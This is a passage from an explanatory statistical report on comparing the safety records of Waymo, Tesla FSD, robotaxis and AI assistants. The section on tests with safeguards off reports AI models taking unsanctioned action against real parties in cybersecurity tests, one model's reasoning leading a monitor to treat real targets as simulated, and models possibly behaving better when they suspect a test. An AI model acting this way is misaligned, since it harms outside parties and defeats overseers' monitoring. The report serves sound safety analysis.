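Weighting the last column by Waymo's shares gives about 1.08. Chen and colleagues got 1.07 from unrounded figures. Adjusting for the hours when Waymo drives therefore raises the human benchmark by about 7%, much less than adjusting for where it drives.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo later adjusted for place and time together in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using more detailed traffic data from four counties. They found that people who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, depending on the type of crash. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 82% below this benchmark. That meant 359 fewer injury crashes, 189 of which would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am.

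The location adjustment has weaknesses, most of which Chen and colleagues discuss. The federal traffic data lack road-by-road counts for many local streets, and police sometimes record a crash in the wrong place. Larger cells reduce these errors but hide some of the variation the adjustment is meant to capture. The method also can't adjust for severe weather, because nobody has data on how many miles people drive in it. Waymo's cars do not drive in the heaviest fog, rain or blowing sand, so the human figures include some crashes in conditions the cars avoid. Such weather is rare in these cities, so the effect is probably small.

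### Results by city

Waymo publishes results with the location adjustment, but not the time adjustment, for its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026:

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Injury crashes | Airbag crashes | Serious injury or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −77% | −90% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −84% | −94% |
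| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −77% | −100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | −90% | −100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | −92% | −100% |
| **All** | **271.3** | **0.67** | **3.77** | **−82%** | **−82%** | **−95%** |

The percentages are indirectly standardized, so they do not rank Waymo's driving by city. The human benchmark for injury crashes is so high in San Francisco that Waymo's reduction is largest there, even though its cars have more of these crashes per mile there than in Phoenix or Austin.

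San Francisco also strongly affects the total. It accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73% instead of 82%.

Most of Waymo's 82% reduction does not depend on the location adjustment or the correction for unreported injury crashes. According to Waymo's (2025) release notes, the location adjustment raised the overall injury benchmark by 29%, using data to July 2024. If that still holds, the reduction would be 77% without the location adjustment and about 66% without either adjustment.

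### Two figures for San Francisco

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS found 35% fewer crashes there. The two figures differ in three ways.

The figures measure different outcomes because the IIHS figure also includes crashes with only property damage. Waymo's advantage across the study's four cities was smaller for all reportable crashes than for injury crashes alone.

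The data also cover different periods. The IIHS data end in December 2024, but Waymo's figure includes 82 million miles in the San Francisco area, many of them driven since then with newer software.

Finally, Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for location within the city and for unreported injuries, and IIHS does neither. Removing both adjustments, using the 38% that Chen and colleagues found for location, lowers the benchmark from 6.71 to about 3.3 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be 80% lower than this benchmark. So these adjustments explain only about 10 of the 55 percentage points between the two figures, and differences in outcome and period must explain most of the rest.

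The choice of outcome may matter especially in San Francisco because California requires police to report only injury crashes to its database, and some agencies send few or none of the others. Waymo stopped showing police-reported crashes on its main page partly for this reason. If many minor human crashes are missing, a comparison that includes minor crashes makes Waymo look worse than it is. But Los Angeles is also in California, and IIHS found a 71% reduction there. Underreporting could explain the difference between the two cities only if it is much worse in San Francisco.

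The 90% figure is the better guide to injuries. The 35% figure is probably too low as an estimate for all reportable crashes, though the published data do not show by how much.

### Motorway miles

Both human benchmarks leave out motorways, so the treatment of motorways does not explain the gap. Waymo says that it has driven only limited miles on motorways, but not whether the 271.3 million miles include those miles. Its published total of 841 fewer injury crashes equals (3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3, so it applied the surface-street benchmark to every mile, including any on motorways.

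If some of Waymo's miles were on motorways, the surface-street benchmark is too high for them. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) gives the first human benchmarks for motorways, which are 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta. Each is a little over a third of the corresponding surface-street figure on Waymo's page. If 10% of Waymo's miles were on motorways with rates that low, the overall reduction would be 81% instead of 82%, and with 30% it would be 78%. The mismatch matters little so far, but it will grow as Waymo's cars use motorways more. Waymo could avoid it by treating road type as a stratum.

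### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) includes several of these checks in its recommended practices for such studies. The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) list was written after a two-day meeting of researchers from universities, insurers and automated-vehicle companies. It should also help readers judge the quality of a study, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024).

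Its central requirement, as Lin and colleagues summarise it, is to align the crashes and the exposure on both sides while accounting for geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain. It also recommends stating results as crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one system goes 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

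The checklist is becoming an international standard, and Waymo has published an assessment of its own compliance. Because Waymo employees helped write the checklist, that assessment is weaker evidence than an outsider's recalculation would be. Waymo publishes its mileage for every cell, so an outsider could do that recalculation.

Without mileage data, researchers have to work from crashes alone. The *induced exposure* approach uses a type of crash that the technology should not affect as a stand-in for mileage. Studies of automatic braking, for instance, have used crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues argue in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the method suits driverless cars poorly, because the system controls all of the driving and so may affect every type of crash. Other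 studies, including Jang's, compare the mix of crash types. This can reveal where a system is relatively weak, but if its crash rate doubled in every situation, the mix would stay the same.

### Regression

Standardization becomes impractical with many variables. Four types of road, four levels of traffic, three kinds of weather and two light conditions make 96 strata, and FSD's 382 major collisions would average only four in each. A regression model can adjust for all of these variables without a reliable rate in every combination. For incident counts, the usual choice is *Poisson regression*, which here would take this form:

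**log(expected collisions) = log(miles) + a + b × FSD + c_s**

The variable FSD is 1 for miles driven with the system and 0 for manual miles, and c_s is the effect of road type s. The adjusted rate ratio is e^b. Fitting the model to the 2025 collisions gives a ratio of 0.51, the same as the ratio from indirect standardization.

Adding more variables would add more terms to the model. The model needs less data because it makes assumptions. This version assumes that FSD reduces collisions by the same proportion on every type of road, which fits the data poorly. The ratio is 0.31 on arterial roads and 0.60 on local streets, and chance alone would produce differences as large as those in the table only about 3% of the time. An analyst can let the effect vary by type of road, but then the model again needs enough collisions on each type to estimate the effect there.

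Tesla fits a separate regression for each type of road and adjusts for nothing else, so the results match simple division almost exactly. The regressions do help estimate the uncertainty. Where the variance of the daily collision counts is more than twice their mean, as for manual driving on motorways, Tesla switches to a *negative binomial* model, which allows for the extra variation and gives wider confidence intervals.

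### Where the systems do not overlap

All of these methods need some overlap in the systems' exposure. Direct standardization needs exposure for both systems in every stratum of the common mix. Indirect standardization only needs the reference to cover the strata where the system under study operates, so a restricted system can be compared with a broad reference, but often not the other way round. Chen and colleagues had to drop only 0.01% of Waymo's miles for lack of human traffic data in the same cells.

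The billing assistant and general assistant from the first example overlap only on questions about bills. At the general assistant's incident rate for these questions, the billing assistant's million conversations would have led to 10 incidents. They led to 20, a ratio of 2. This comparison covers all of the billing assistant's use and 80% of the general assistant's. The billing assistant's rate can't be adjusted to the general assistant's mix, because that requires its incident rate for medical questions, and it has answered none.

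A regression will still produce an estimate of the billing assistant's rate on medicine. The general assistant's rate is 10 per million on bills and 200 on medicine, or 20 times as high. The billing assistant's rate on bills is 20 per million, so a model in which effects multiply would predict 20 × 20 = 400 medical incidents per million, while one in which they add would predict 20 + 190 = 210. Both models fit the recorded data perfectly, so we can't tell from either record which is closer to the truth. On the general assistant's mix, they would give the billing assistant overall rates of 96 and 58 per million.

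Overlap has to hold for combinations of variables as well. Two driving systems may both have many miles at night and many miles in rain, while only one has driven on rainy nights. A regression without a term for that combination will estimate the other system's rate on rainy nights from the other conditions, and its output will not show that the data are missing.

An analyst can calculate how low the missing rate would have to be to change the ranking, without predicting the rate itself. On the general assistant's mix, the billing assistant would have 0.8 × 20 = 16 incidents per million from billing questions, plus a fifth of its unknown medical rate, compared with the general assistant's total of 48. The billing assistant would have the lower total only if it caused fewer than 160 incidents per million medical questions. It would then have to do better than the general assistant on medical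 questions, even though it does worse on billing questions.

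## Separating the system from its users, supervisors and safeguards

Two systems can do the same tasks in the same places but differ in who uses them and in what stops errors from causing harm. Restricted products often have vetted or trained users, a person who reviews the output, and extra filters. Open products also attract novices, vulnerable people and people who intend harm.

In an invented case, a hospital gives its nurses a medical assistant, and another company offers the same model to the public as a chatbot. The model makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million answers in both products:

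| Dangerous errors per million answers | Hospital assistant | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after an extra filter | 500 | 1,000 (no filter) |
| Left after the user has read the answer | 100 | 800 |
| Left after a doctor's review | 50 | 800 (no review) |

The public chatbot causes 16 times as much harm per answer as the hospital's system, though both use the same model. If the chatbot's maker switched to a model that made a quarter as many errors, it would still cause four times as much harm per answer as the hospital's.

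Users also affect how many errors the model makes. A nurse will probably type in the patient's weight and current medicines, while a worried parent may leave them out. Some users also want a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. A tool that only nurses can log into will receive few harmful requests, so its clean record is no evidence of how the model would respond to them.

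If the hospital plans to save money by dropping the doctor's review, it should expect 100 harmful errors per million, not 50.

### The driver and the system

Supervised driving is the best-documented case. A driver using Tesla's FSD decides when to switch it on and is supposed to take over when it gets into difficulty, so the collision record reflects the combined performance of the driver and the system.

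Two former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the clips. If such a takeover succeeds, no collision enters the record. In simplified form:

**recorded collision rate = u × (1 − c)**

Here u is the rate FSD would have with nobody supervising it, and c is the share of those collisions that drivers prevent. The formula ignores collisions that drivers cause by taking over. FSD's recorded rate in 2025 was 0.20 major collisions per million miles. If drivers prevented half of the collisions, u would be 0.4. If they prevented 95%, u would be 4, and at 99% it would be 20.

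Manually driven Teslas would have had about 0.39 major collisions per million miles on the same mix of roads. So if drivers prevented more than about half of FSD's potential collisions, FSD alone would be more dangerous than an ordinary Tesla driver. Whether they did can't be determined from the collision record. Counting takeovers wouldn't be enough either, because drivers also take over for convenience, and someone would have to judge what would have happened without each takeover.

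Tesla attributes its low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and the monitoring that keeps the driver attentive. It argues that judging FSD by its manoeuvres alone would mischaracterise the design. That is fair for a supervised product, but it makes the record weak support for removing the supervision. In November 2025 Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics and then, essentially, allow people to text while driving, although those statistics come from drivers whom Tesla required to watch the road.

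Supervision may also get worse as the system gets better. Suppose an update cuts u from 4 to 2, but drivers relax and prevent only 85% of the collisions instead of 95%. The recorded rate then rises from 0.2 to 0.3 even though the software has improved. As evidence against complacency, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after an attention warning. But Koopman considers the monitoring lenient enough to let FSD stay on when the driver is inattentive, and a lenient monitor would give few warnings even if drivers were complacent.

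A system's safety record can depend on who supervises it. In Europe, Tesla's own trained operators drove over 793,000 miles using FSD with as little human input as possible. Tesla reports no collisions "due to" FSD's performance, a count that excludes collisions with other causes. At the rates of Tesla's North American customers, about 0.6 collisions, major and minor combined, would be expected over that distance, so the result can't show whether trained operators do better or worse than customers.

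### When drivers switch it on

According to Reuters, research has found that motorists often avoid using driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, a condition that is also dangerous for human drivers. In both cases, the harder miles count as manual driving.

A Tesla study of signalled lane changes in October and November 2025 indicates how much room there is for such choices. It included only cars with the Hardware 4 computer whose owners had opted in to FSD, yet these owners still made 39% of lane changes on motorways and 65% on other roads by hand.

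The results of that study are hard to take at face value. On motorways, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, compared with 528 in 106 million by hand, a reduction of 99%. For motorway driving as a whole, Tesla's figures show only a 52% reduction in minor collisions. FSD may be exceptionally good at changing lanes, but drivers who have FSD may also be changing lanes by hand because of a blocked lane or a late exit, and those lane changes would be riskier whether the driver or FSD made them.

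### Older cars and Tesla's own fleet

Comparisons with the national average also set newer cars against older ones. Reuters gives the average age of a Tesla as 4.1 years, against 12.8 for all American vehicles. Ten safety researchers told Reuters that this age gap skews the results, because nearly all carmakers have recently added features such as automatic emergency braking.

Tesla's records suggest how large the effect could be. In 2025, its early cars, which lack these features, had two to three times as many major collisions per mile as its later ones, depending on the type of road, with humans driving both. Age and equipment may not explain all of that difference, since the owners may differ too. Koopman notes that, off the motorways, even Teslas from before 2014 averaged 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with Tesla's estimate of 505,000 for the average American vehicle.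 Better drivers, safer areas or missing crash reports could each explain that gap between cars of similar age.

In Tesla's November 2025 report, cars using FSD have a 5.9-fold safety advantage over the national average. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have a 3.3-fold advantage, so that factor of 3.3 is not due to FSD.

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one. This comparison can exclude the oldest cars, and it still shows about half as many major collisions per mile with FSD as without it when the mix of roads is equal.

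Three differences remain. The manual group may still contain older cars. Owners who pay for FSD may be more careful or live in places with better roads, as Koopman suggests. Drivers also still choose when to use FSD. Tesla could deal with the first two differences by limiting its collision tables to Hardware 4 cars whose owners have opted in, as it did for lane changes. The third would remain and, judging by the lane-change figures, could be large.

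So Tesla is right about which of its comparisons is fairest. But it goes too far in calling FSD's safety advantage "clear and undeniable".

### Two ideas from drug safety

Researchers who study the side effects of medicines have long dealt with both the choice of when to use a product and its use outside the permitted scope.

*Confounding by indication* occurs when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. Spironolactone, a heart failure drug, is a clear example because a randomized trial had already measured its effect. In that trial, Pitt and colleagues (1999) found that it cut the risk of death by 30% in patients with severe heart failure. But in British general-practice records, Freemantle and colleagues (2013), in *Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data*, found that patients on the drug were more likely to die than those who were not, because doctors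 had prescribed it to sicker patients. The excess remained even after the researchers matched patients on their recorded characteristics, since the records did not fully capture how ill people were.

The bias with FSD is probably the opposite of the bias with spironolactone, which looked harmful because doctors gave it to the patients in most danger. Drivers seem to use FSD where there is least danger, which makes it look safe.

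*Off-label use* means prescribing a medicine for a purpose that the regulator has not approved. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec. The rate of adverse events was 19.7 per 10,000 person-months for off-label use and 12.5 for approved use. After adjustment, the risk was 44% higher for off-label use. But when strong scientific evidence supported the off-label use, the risk was about the same as for approved use.

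The equivalent for an AI system is actual use outside its permitted scope. Koopman, for example, cites anecdotal reports of drunk drivers relying on FSD. An operator that logs in-scope and out-of-scope use separately can publish a rate for each, as the Quebec study did. The in-scope rate is the better guide to how the system performs as designed, while the combined rate is the better guide to what happens when it is released. The Quebec result is also a reason not to assume that all out-of-scope use is dangerous.

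### Better comparisons

No single method removes all of these differences:

| Method | What it deals with | What it needs | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same user with and without the system | Lasting traits of the user, such as caution | Logs linking each person's use to their incidents | Why the user switched it on at that moment |
| Staggered rollout | The choice of when to use it, if the analyst counts all use | Release dates unrelated to risk, and records for everyone before and after | Other changes that affect only one group |
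| Randomized rollout | Known and unknown differences between the groups, apart from chance | An operator willing to assign access by lot, and a great deal of use | Low take-up, or people who get access anyway |
| Matching | Differences in recorded variables | Detailed records of users and conditions | Anything unrecorded |
| An outcome the system can't affect | Reveals bias without removing it | A type of incident outside the system's influence | An outcome that the system does affect |
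| Sensitivity calculation | Shows how strong a bias would have to be | Only the rate ratio | Whether such a bias exists |

For the same-user method, suppose 1,000 drivers each had one collision last year and each drove 30% of their miles with the system on. If the system made no difference, about 300 of the collisions would have happened with it on. If only 180 did, the rate ratio is (180 / 30) / (820 / 70) = 0.51. Drivers without a collision don't affect this ratio, and a reckless driver is compared only with himself. But if all 1,000 drivers switched the system off in heavy rain, the ratio would still make the system look safer than it is.

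A rollout avoids that problem because the analyst compares people who have access to the system with people who don't, and counts all their miles, including those driven by hand, so it doesn't matter when drivers choose to use the system. Suppose that in a staggered rollout, collisions per million miles fall from 0.60 to 0.51 in the region that gets the system first, and from 0.50 to 0.48 in the region still waiting. The ratios are 0.85 and 0.96, so the estimated effect is 0.85 / 0.96 = 0.89, or 11% fewer collisions over all driving. This estimate is valid only if collision rates in the two regions would have changed by the same proportion without the system.

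Randomization makes that assumption much safer, but it dilutes the effect. If people with access use the system for 20% of their miles, and it halves the collision risk on those miles, which would otherwise be average, their total collisions fall by only 10%. At the 2025 rate for manually driven Teslas, about 0.5 major collisions per million miles, each group would need roughly 3 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Few companies could manage that, but Tesla says its American cars cover over 30 billion miles a year. It could run the experiment in a year with about a tenth of that fleet in each group, for example by giving free access to randomly chosen owners.

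Matching takes fewer resources, but the spironolactone study shows the risk of relying on it. For FSD, Tesla lacks fleet-wide breakdowns of the factors an analyst would first want to match, such as weather and traffic. Its tests in six European cities use fixed routes and record the conditions, but they produce pass rates in set situations, such as 98.9% at roundabouts, which can't be compared with customers' collision rates.

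Epidemiologists call an outcome that the treatment can't affect a *negative control*. For FSD, one candidate is being hit from behind after the car has waited ten seconds at a red light. If cars using FSD had 30% fewer of these collisions per mile than manually driven ones, the likely explanation would be quieter roads or safer times of day, and the analyst should suspect that part of FSD's advantage in other collisions has the same cause. This check works better for a Level 2 feature than for a comparison of fleets that differ in everything the car does. Even with a Level 2 feature, the ten-second wait is needed because FSD may influence how abruptly the car stops.

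### How strong would the bias have to be?

The *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017), gives an answer when none of the better designs is available. For a ratio RR above 1, it is:

**E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))**

If the ratio is below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. On motorways, FSD had 0.55 times as many major collisions per mile as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The inverse is 1.82, so the E-value is 1.82 + √(1.82 × 0.82) = 3.0.

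An unmeasured factor, such as heavy traffic, could explain the whole difference if it tripled the risk of a collision and was three times as common in manual driving. If heavy traffic was only twice as common in manual driving, it would have to raise the risk tenfold to explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.46 to 0.66, and the E-value is 2.4 at the upper end, which is closest to no effect.

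Whether an E-value of 3.0 is reassuring depends on what is known about the likely factors. The early Teslas had three times the motorway collision rate of the later ones, so risk can differ threefold between groups of Teslas. It is less clear that any single condition is also three times as common in manual motorway driving as in motorway driving with FSD. But traffic, weather, the age of the car and the caution of its owner could act together, and the E-value applies to their combined effect. FSD's advantage on motorways could be partly real, but a bias large enough to erase it is plausible.

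The calculation covers only differences that influence both the use of FSD and the risk. It doesn't help separate the effect of the software from the effect of the driver's takeovers, because takeovers are part of how the product works.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Vetted users sometimes get fewer safeguards than the public, which reverses the usual pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, can switch off developers' cybersecurity filters because it is a trusted tester. In July 2026, some of the models it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the number involving its Mythos 5 model:

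| Model | Test runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **122** | **10** | **8%** |

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The alarming 21% figure is the rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaved in one difficult exercise with internet access on and the filters off, a combination that UK AISI says does not reflect how the public gets these models. A reader could easily mistake it for the model's general rate of misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the task as impossible to finish within the permitted scope.

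*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four similar incidents, in seven runs, from Anthropic's own tests, again without the filters. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Seven in 481 million would be one run in 69 million, but neither this figure nor the 21% is a rate for public products. The search deliberately included many kinds of tests and training runs, and in most of them the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone.

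Anthropic tried to estimate how many of its three main incidents the missing safeguards would have stopped. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked all three, and the filters in the automatic mode of its coding tool would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious case, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

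That failure affects how to calculate the combined effect of safeguards. The hospital example multiplied the shares that got past each layer, as if the layers failed independently. If a model's mistaken reasoning also misleads the monitor, the errors that most need catching are the most likely to get through, and the true rate will be higher than the calculated one. A replay also can't show whether a model would have stopped or tried another way after a filter blocked it.

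A test without safeguards can still be useful for comparing models if all are tested under the same conditions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios with the filters off. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The other five did so in 7% or fewer, and two of them never did.

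Even these differences may not be entirely due to the models' respect for limits. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the scenario was a test of their alignment, while Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so its 32% is also hard to interpret. The researchers also say they have no evidence of how far the findings apply outside cybersecurity exercises.

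Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That judgement is plausible but not based on measurement. To measure how likely the behaviour is, a company would have to record for every run which safeguards were on, which tools the model had and who was supervising, and compare incident rates within each configuration.

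## Comparing systems with few incidents or none

Dividing a safety record by road, user or safeguard leaves fewer incidents in each part, and none in some. A new or rarely used system may have very few incidents even before its record is divided. A rate calculated from so few incidents may be far from the true rate, so it needs an uncertainty interval.

The usual model is the *Poisson distribution*. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, and m is the expected number (the rate times the exposure), then:

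**probability of exactly k incidents = e^(−m) × m^k / k!**

This formula gives an *exact 95% interval* for m. Its upper limit is the m at which a count equal to or below the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the m at which a count equal to or above it would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
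| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing the limits for the incident count by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. With three incidents, the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times that rate.

### The rule of three

With no incidents, the formula reduces to e^(−m), which equals 0.05 when m is 3.0. The 95% upper bound on the rate of a system with no incidents in n units of exposure is therefore about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. This bound is one-sided, and the two-sided interval in the table has an upper limit of 3.7/n. Tesla uses the two-sided interval on its European approval dashboard. In early 2024, FSD had no major collisions in 3.4 million miles on arterial roads, and the dashboard gives an upper limit of 1.08 per million miles, while the rule of three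 would give 0.88.

The rule works only if an incident would have been recorded. Tesla's early cars do not log minor collisions, according to a note elsewhere on the same dashboard. The dashboard's count of zero minor collisions in 70 million motorway miles by those cars in North America is therefore meaningless, and so is the upper limit of 0.053 per million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), made this kind of calculation famous. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (3 / 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would have needed 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover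 the second, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

Public use has since produced mileage on that scale. Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. The target of 275 million miles applies only to a record with no deaths. It rises to about 435 million with one death and 578 million with two. Tesla's customers have driven over 6.5 billion miles with FSD, but with a human supervising. Measuring more frequent outcomes, such as injury crashes, takes much less driving.

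### No motorway collisions in 26 million miles

In July 2026 Tesla posted collision figures on X for the five countries that had approved FSD by then: the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium (Alvarez 2026, in *Europe*). Between 10 April and 26 July, cars using FSD had no motorway collisions in 26.0 million miles, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 in 266.8 million.

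The manual rate is 88 / 266.8 = 0.33 collisions per million miles. At that rate, FSD's miles would have produced about 8.6 collisions, and the chance of none would have been e^(−8.6), or about 1 in 5,300. Allowing for chance in the manual count as well makes it about 1 in 3,600, so luck is a poor explanation for FSD having no collisions. The rule of three gives an upper bound on FSD's rate of 3 / 26.0 = 0.115 per million miles, about 35% of the manual rate.

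Tesla published figures for the same comparison before and after July. Tesla North (2026) gives the June figures, and Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, gives those for August:

| Motorway record up to | FSD miles (millions) | FSD collisions | Expected at the manual rate | Upper bound for FSD, per million miles | Manual rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
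| 5 June (Netherlands only) | 10.3 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 26 July (five countries) | 26.0 | 0 | 8.6 | 0.115 | 0.33 |
| 24 August (five countries) | 40.7 | 3 | 15.5 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The June count of zero collisions was much weaker evidence than the July one, because the upper bound it gave for FSD's collision rate was barely below the manual rate. By late August there had been three collisions, and FSD's rate was 0.07 per million miles, still well below the manual rate and within the bound calculated in July.

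Tesla's stated advantage on motorways fell from 8.5 times in July to 5.1 times in August. The 8.5 was not a measured ratio, because dividing by a rate of zero gives no finite answer. Tesla seems to have counted one collision instead of none, which gives 8.6. The manual rate also rose, to 0.53 per million miles over the last four weeks, perhaps because of holiday traffic or because some records arrived late.

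The headline figure for all roads in July, 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD, isn't adjusted for road type. Motorways made up 64% of FSD miles and 45% of manual miles. With the same mix of roads, the ratio would be about 4.3, an estimate based on only six FSD collisions.

According to *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU* (Thai, 2026), Tesla counted FSD and manual driving in the same countries and only from each country's approval date. That removes some differences between the two groups, but drivers still chose when to switch FSD on. The E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured bias would have to be to raise the upper bound to the manual rate, is about 5 for July but only 3.4 for August.

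The zero also came from drivers and software together, and it is almost no evidence about deaths, because even at the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect only 0.3 deaths in 26 million miles. Thai points out that the count is also unaudited. In June, researchers had said that other safety figures Tesla showed to Swedish and Dutch regulators were misleading, according to *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026).

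### Two small counts

Tesla's robotaxis present a different problem because both records are small. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026.

| | With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | Driverless, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to NHTSA | 14 | 24 |
| Miles (estimates) | 800,000 | 2 million |
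| Crashes per million miles | 17.5 | 12 |

The driverless rate is 31% lower. We can test whether chance could explain this by calculating how a fixed total of 38 crashes would divide between the two records if the true rates were equal. The cars with monitors drove 0.8 / 2.8 = 29% of the miles, so each crash would have a 29% chance of belonging to them, and they would have 10.9 of the 38 on average. The binomial distribution gives a 17% chance that they would have 14 or more, or about 34% if a difference in either direction counts.

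Chance could therefore easily explain the difference. The rates may still differ, since the 95% interval for the comparison runs from a driverless rate 66% lower to one 44% higher.

The test also assumes that the counts and miles are correct. The count of 14 matches Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), which used the company's reports to NHTSA. Motorhead finds 19 crashes with monitors in the federal data, apparently because some cars kept their monitors after mid-January. The five later crashes happened during miles that the 800,000-mile estimate leaves out, so using all 19 with that estimate would give a spurious result (p = 0.04).

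The mileage is less certain than the number of crashes. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) extrapolates from a figure of about 700,000 paid miles through November. If that figure excludes trips without a passenger and the cars drove 1.2 million miles, their crash rate was 11.7 per million miles, almost the same as the driverless rate.

The two records also differ in location, since the first comes from Austin and the second includes crashes elsewhere. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes one in Dallas in September, in which the car hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. Motorhead also found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January. If these five are split between the two records by date, removing them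 leaves 12 and 21 crashes and hardly changes the ratio.

The available mileage figures suggest that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have grown more slowly than mileage. Motorhead argues the opposite, citing three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. On 22 July, Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). There had been six to nine reported crashes by then, or at least 16 per million miles. If total mileage reached 2 million by the end of September, the rate after 22 July was at most about 11 per million miles.

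It is unclear what Tesla means by "notable". Some of the crashes were plainly minor or not the robotaxi's fault. In the two reports from mid-June to mid-July, another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, according to EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026).

Low severity also undermines Gioino's claim that the monitored robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers. That figure comes from comparing their 57,000 miles per crash with Tesla's estimate that an average driver goes 229,000 miles between minor collisions. Tesla's collision records leave out any impact that changes the car's speed by less than 8 km/h (5 mph) unless an airbag or similar restraint deploys, while the robotaxi reports include contacts at 1 and 2 mph.

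### Why the smaller count matters most

For two counts a and b, the uncertainty in the rate ratio depends approximately on:

**standard error of log(rate ratio) = √(1/a + 1/b)**

The smaller count contributes the larger fraction, so it has more effect on the width of the interval. For the robotaxis, √(1/14 + 1/24) = 0.34, so the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 1.9 in each direction. Even if Tesla's driverless fleet drove long enough to make the second fraction negligible, the factor would still be about 1.7, because the monitored record would still contain only 14 crashes.

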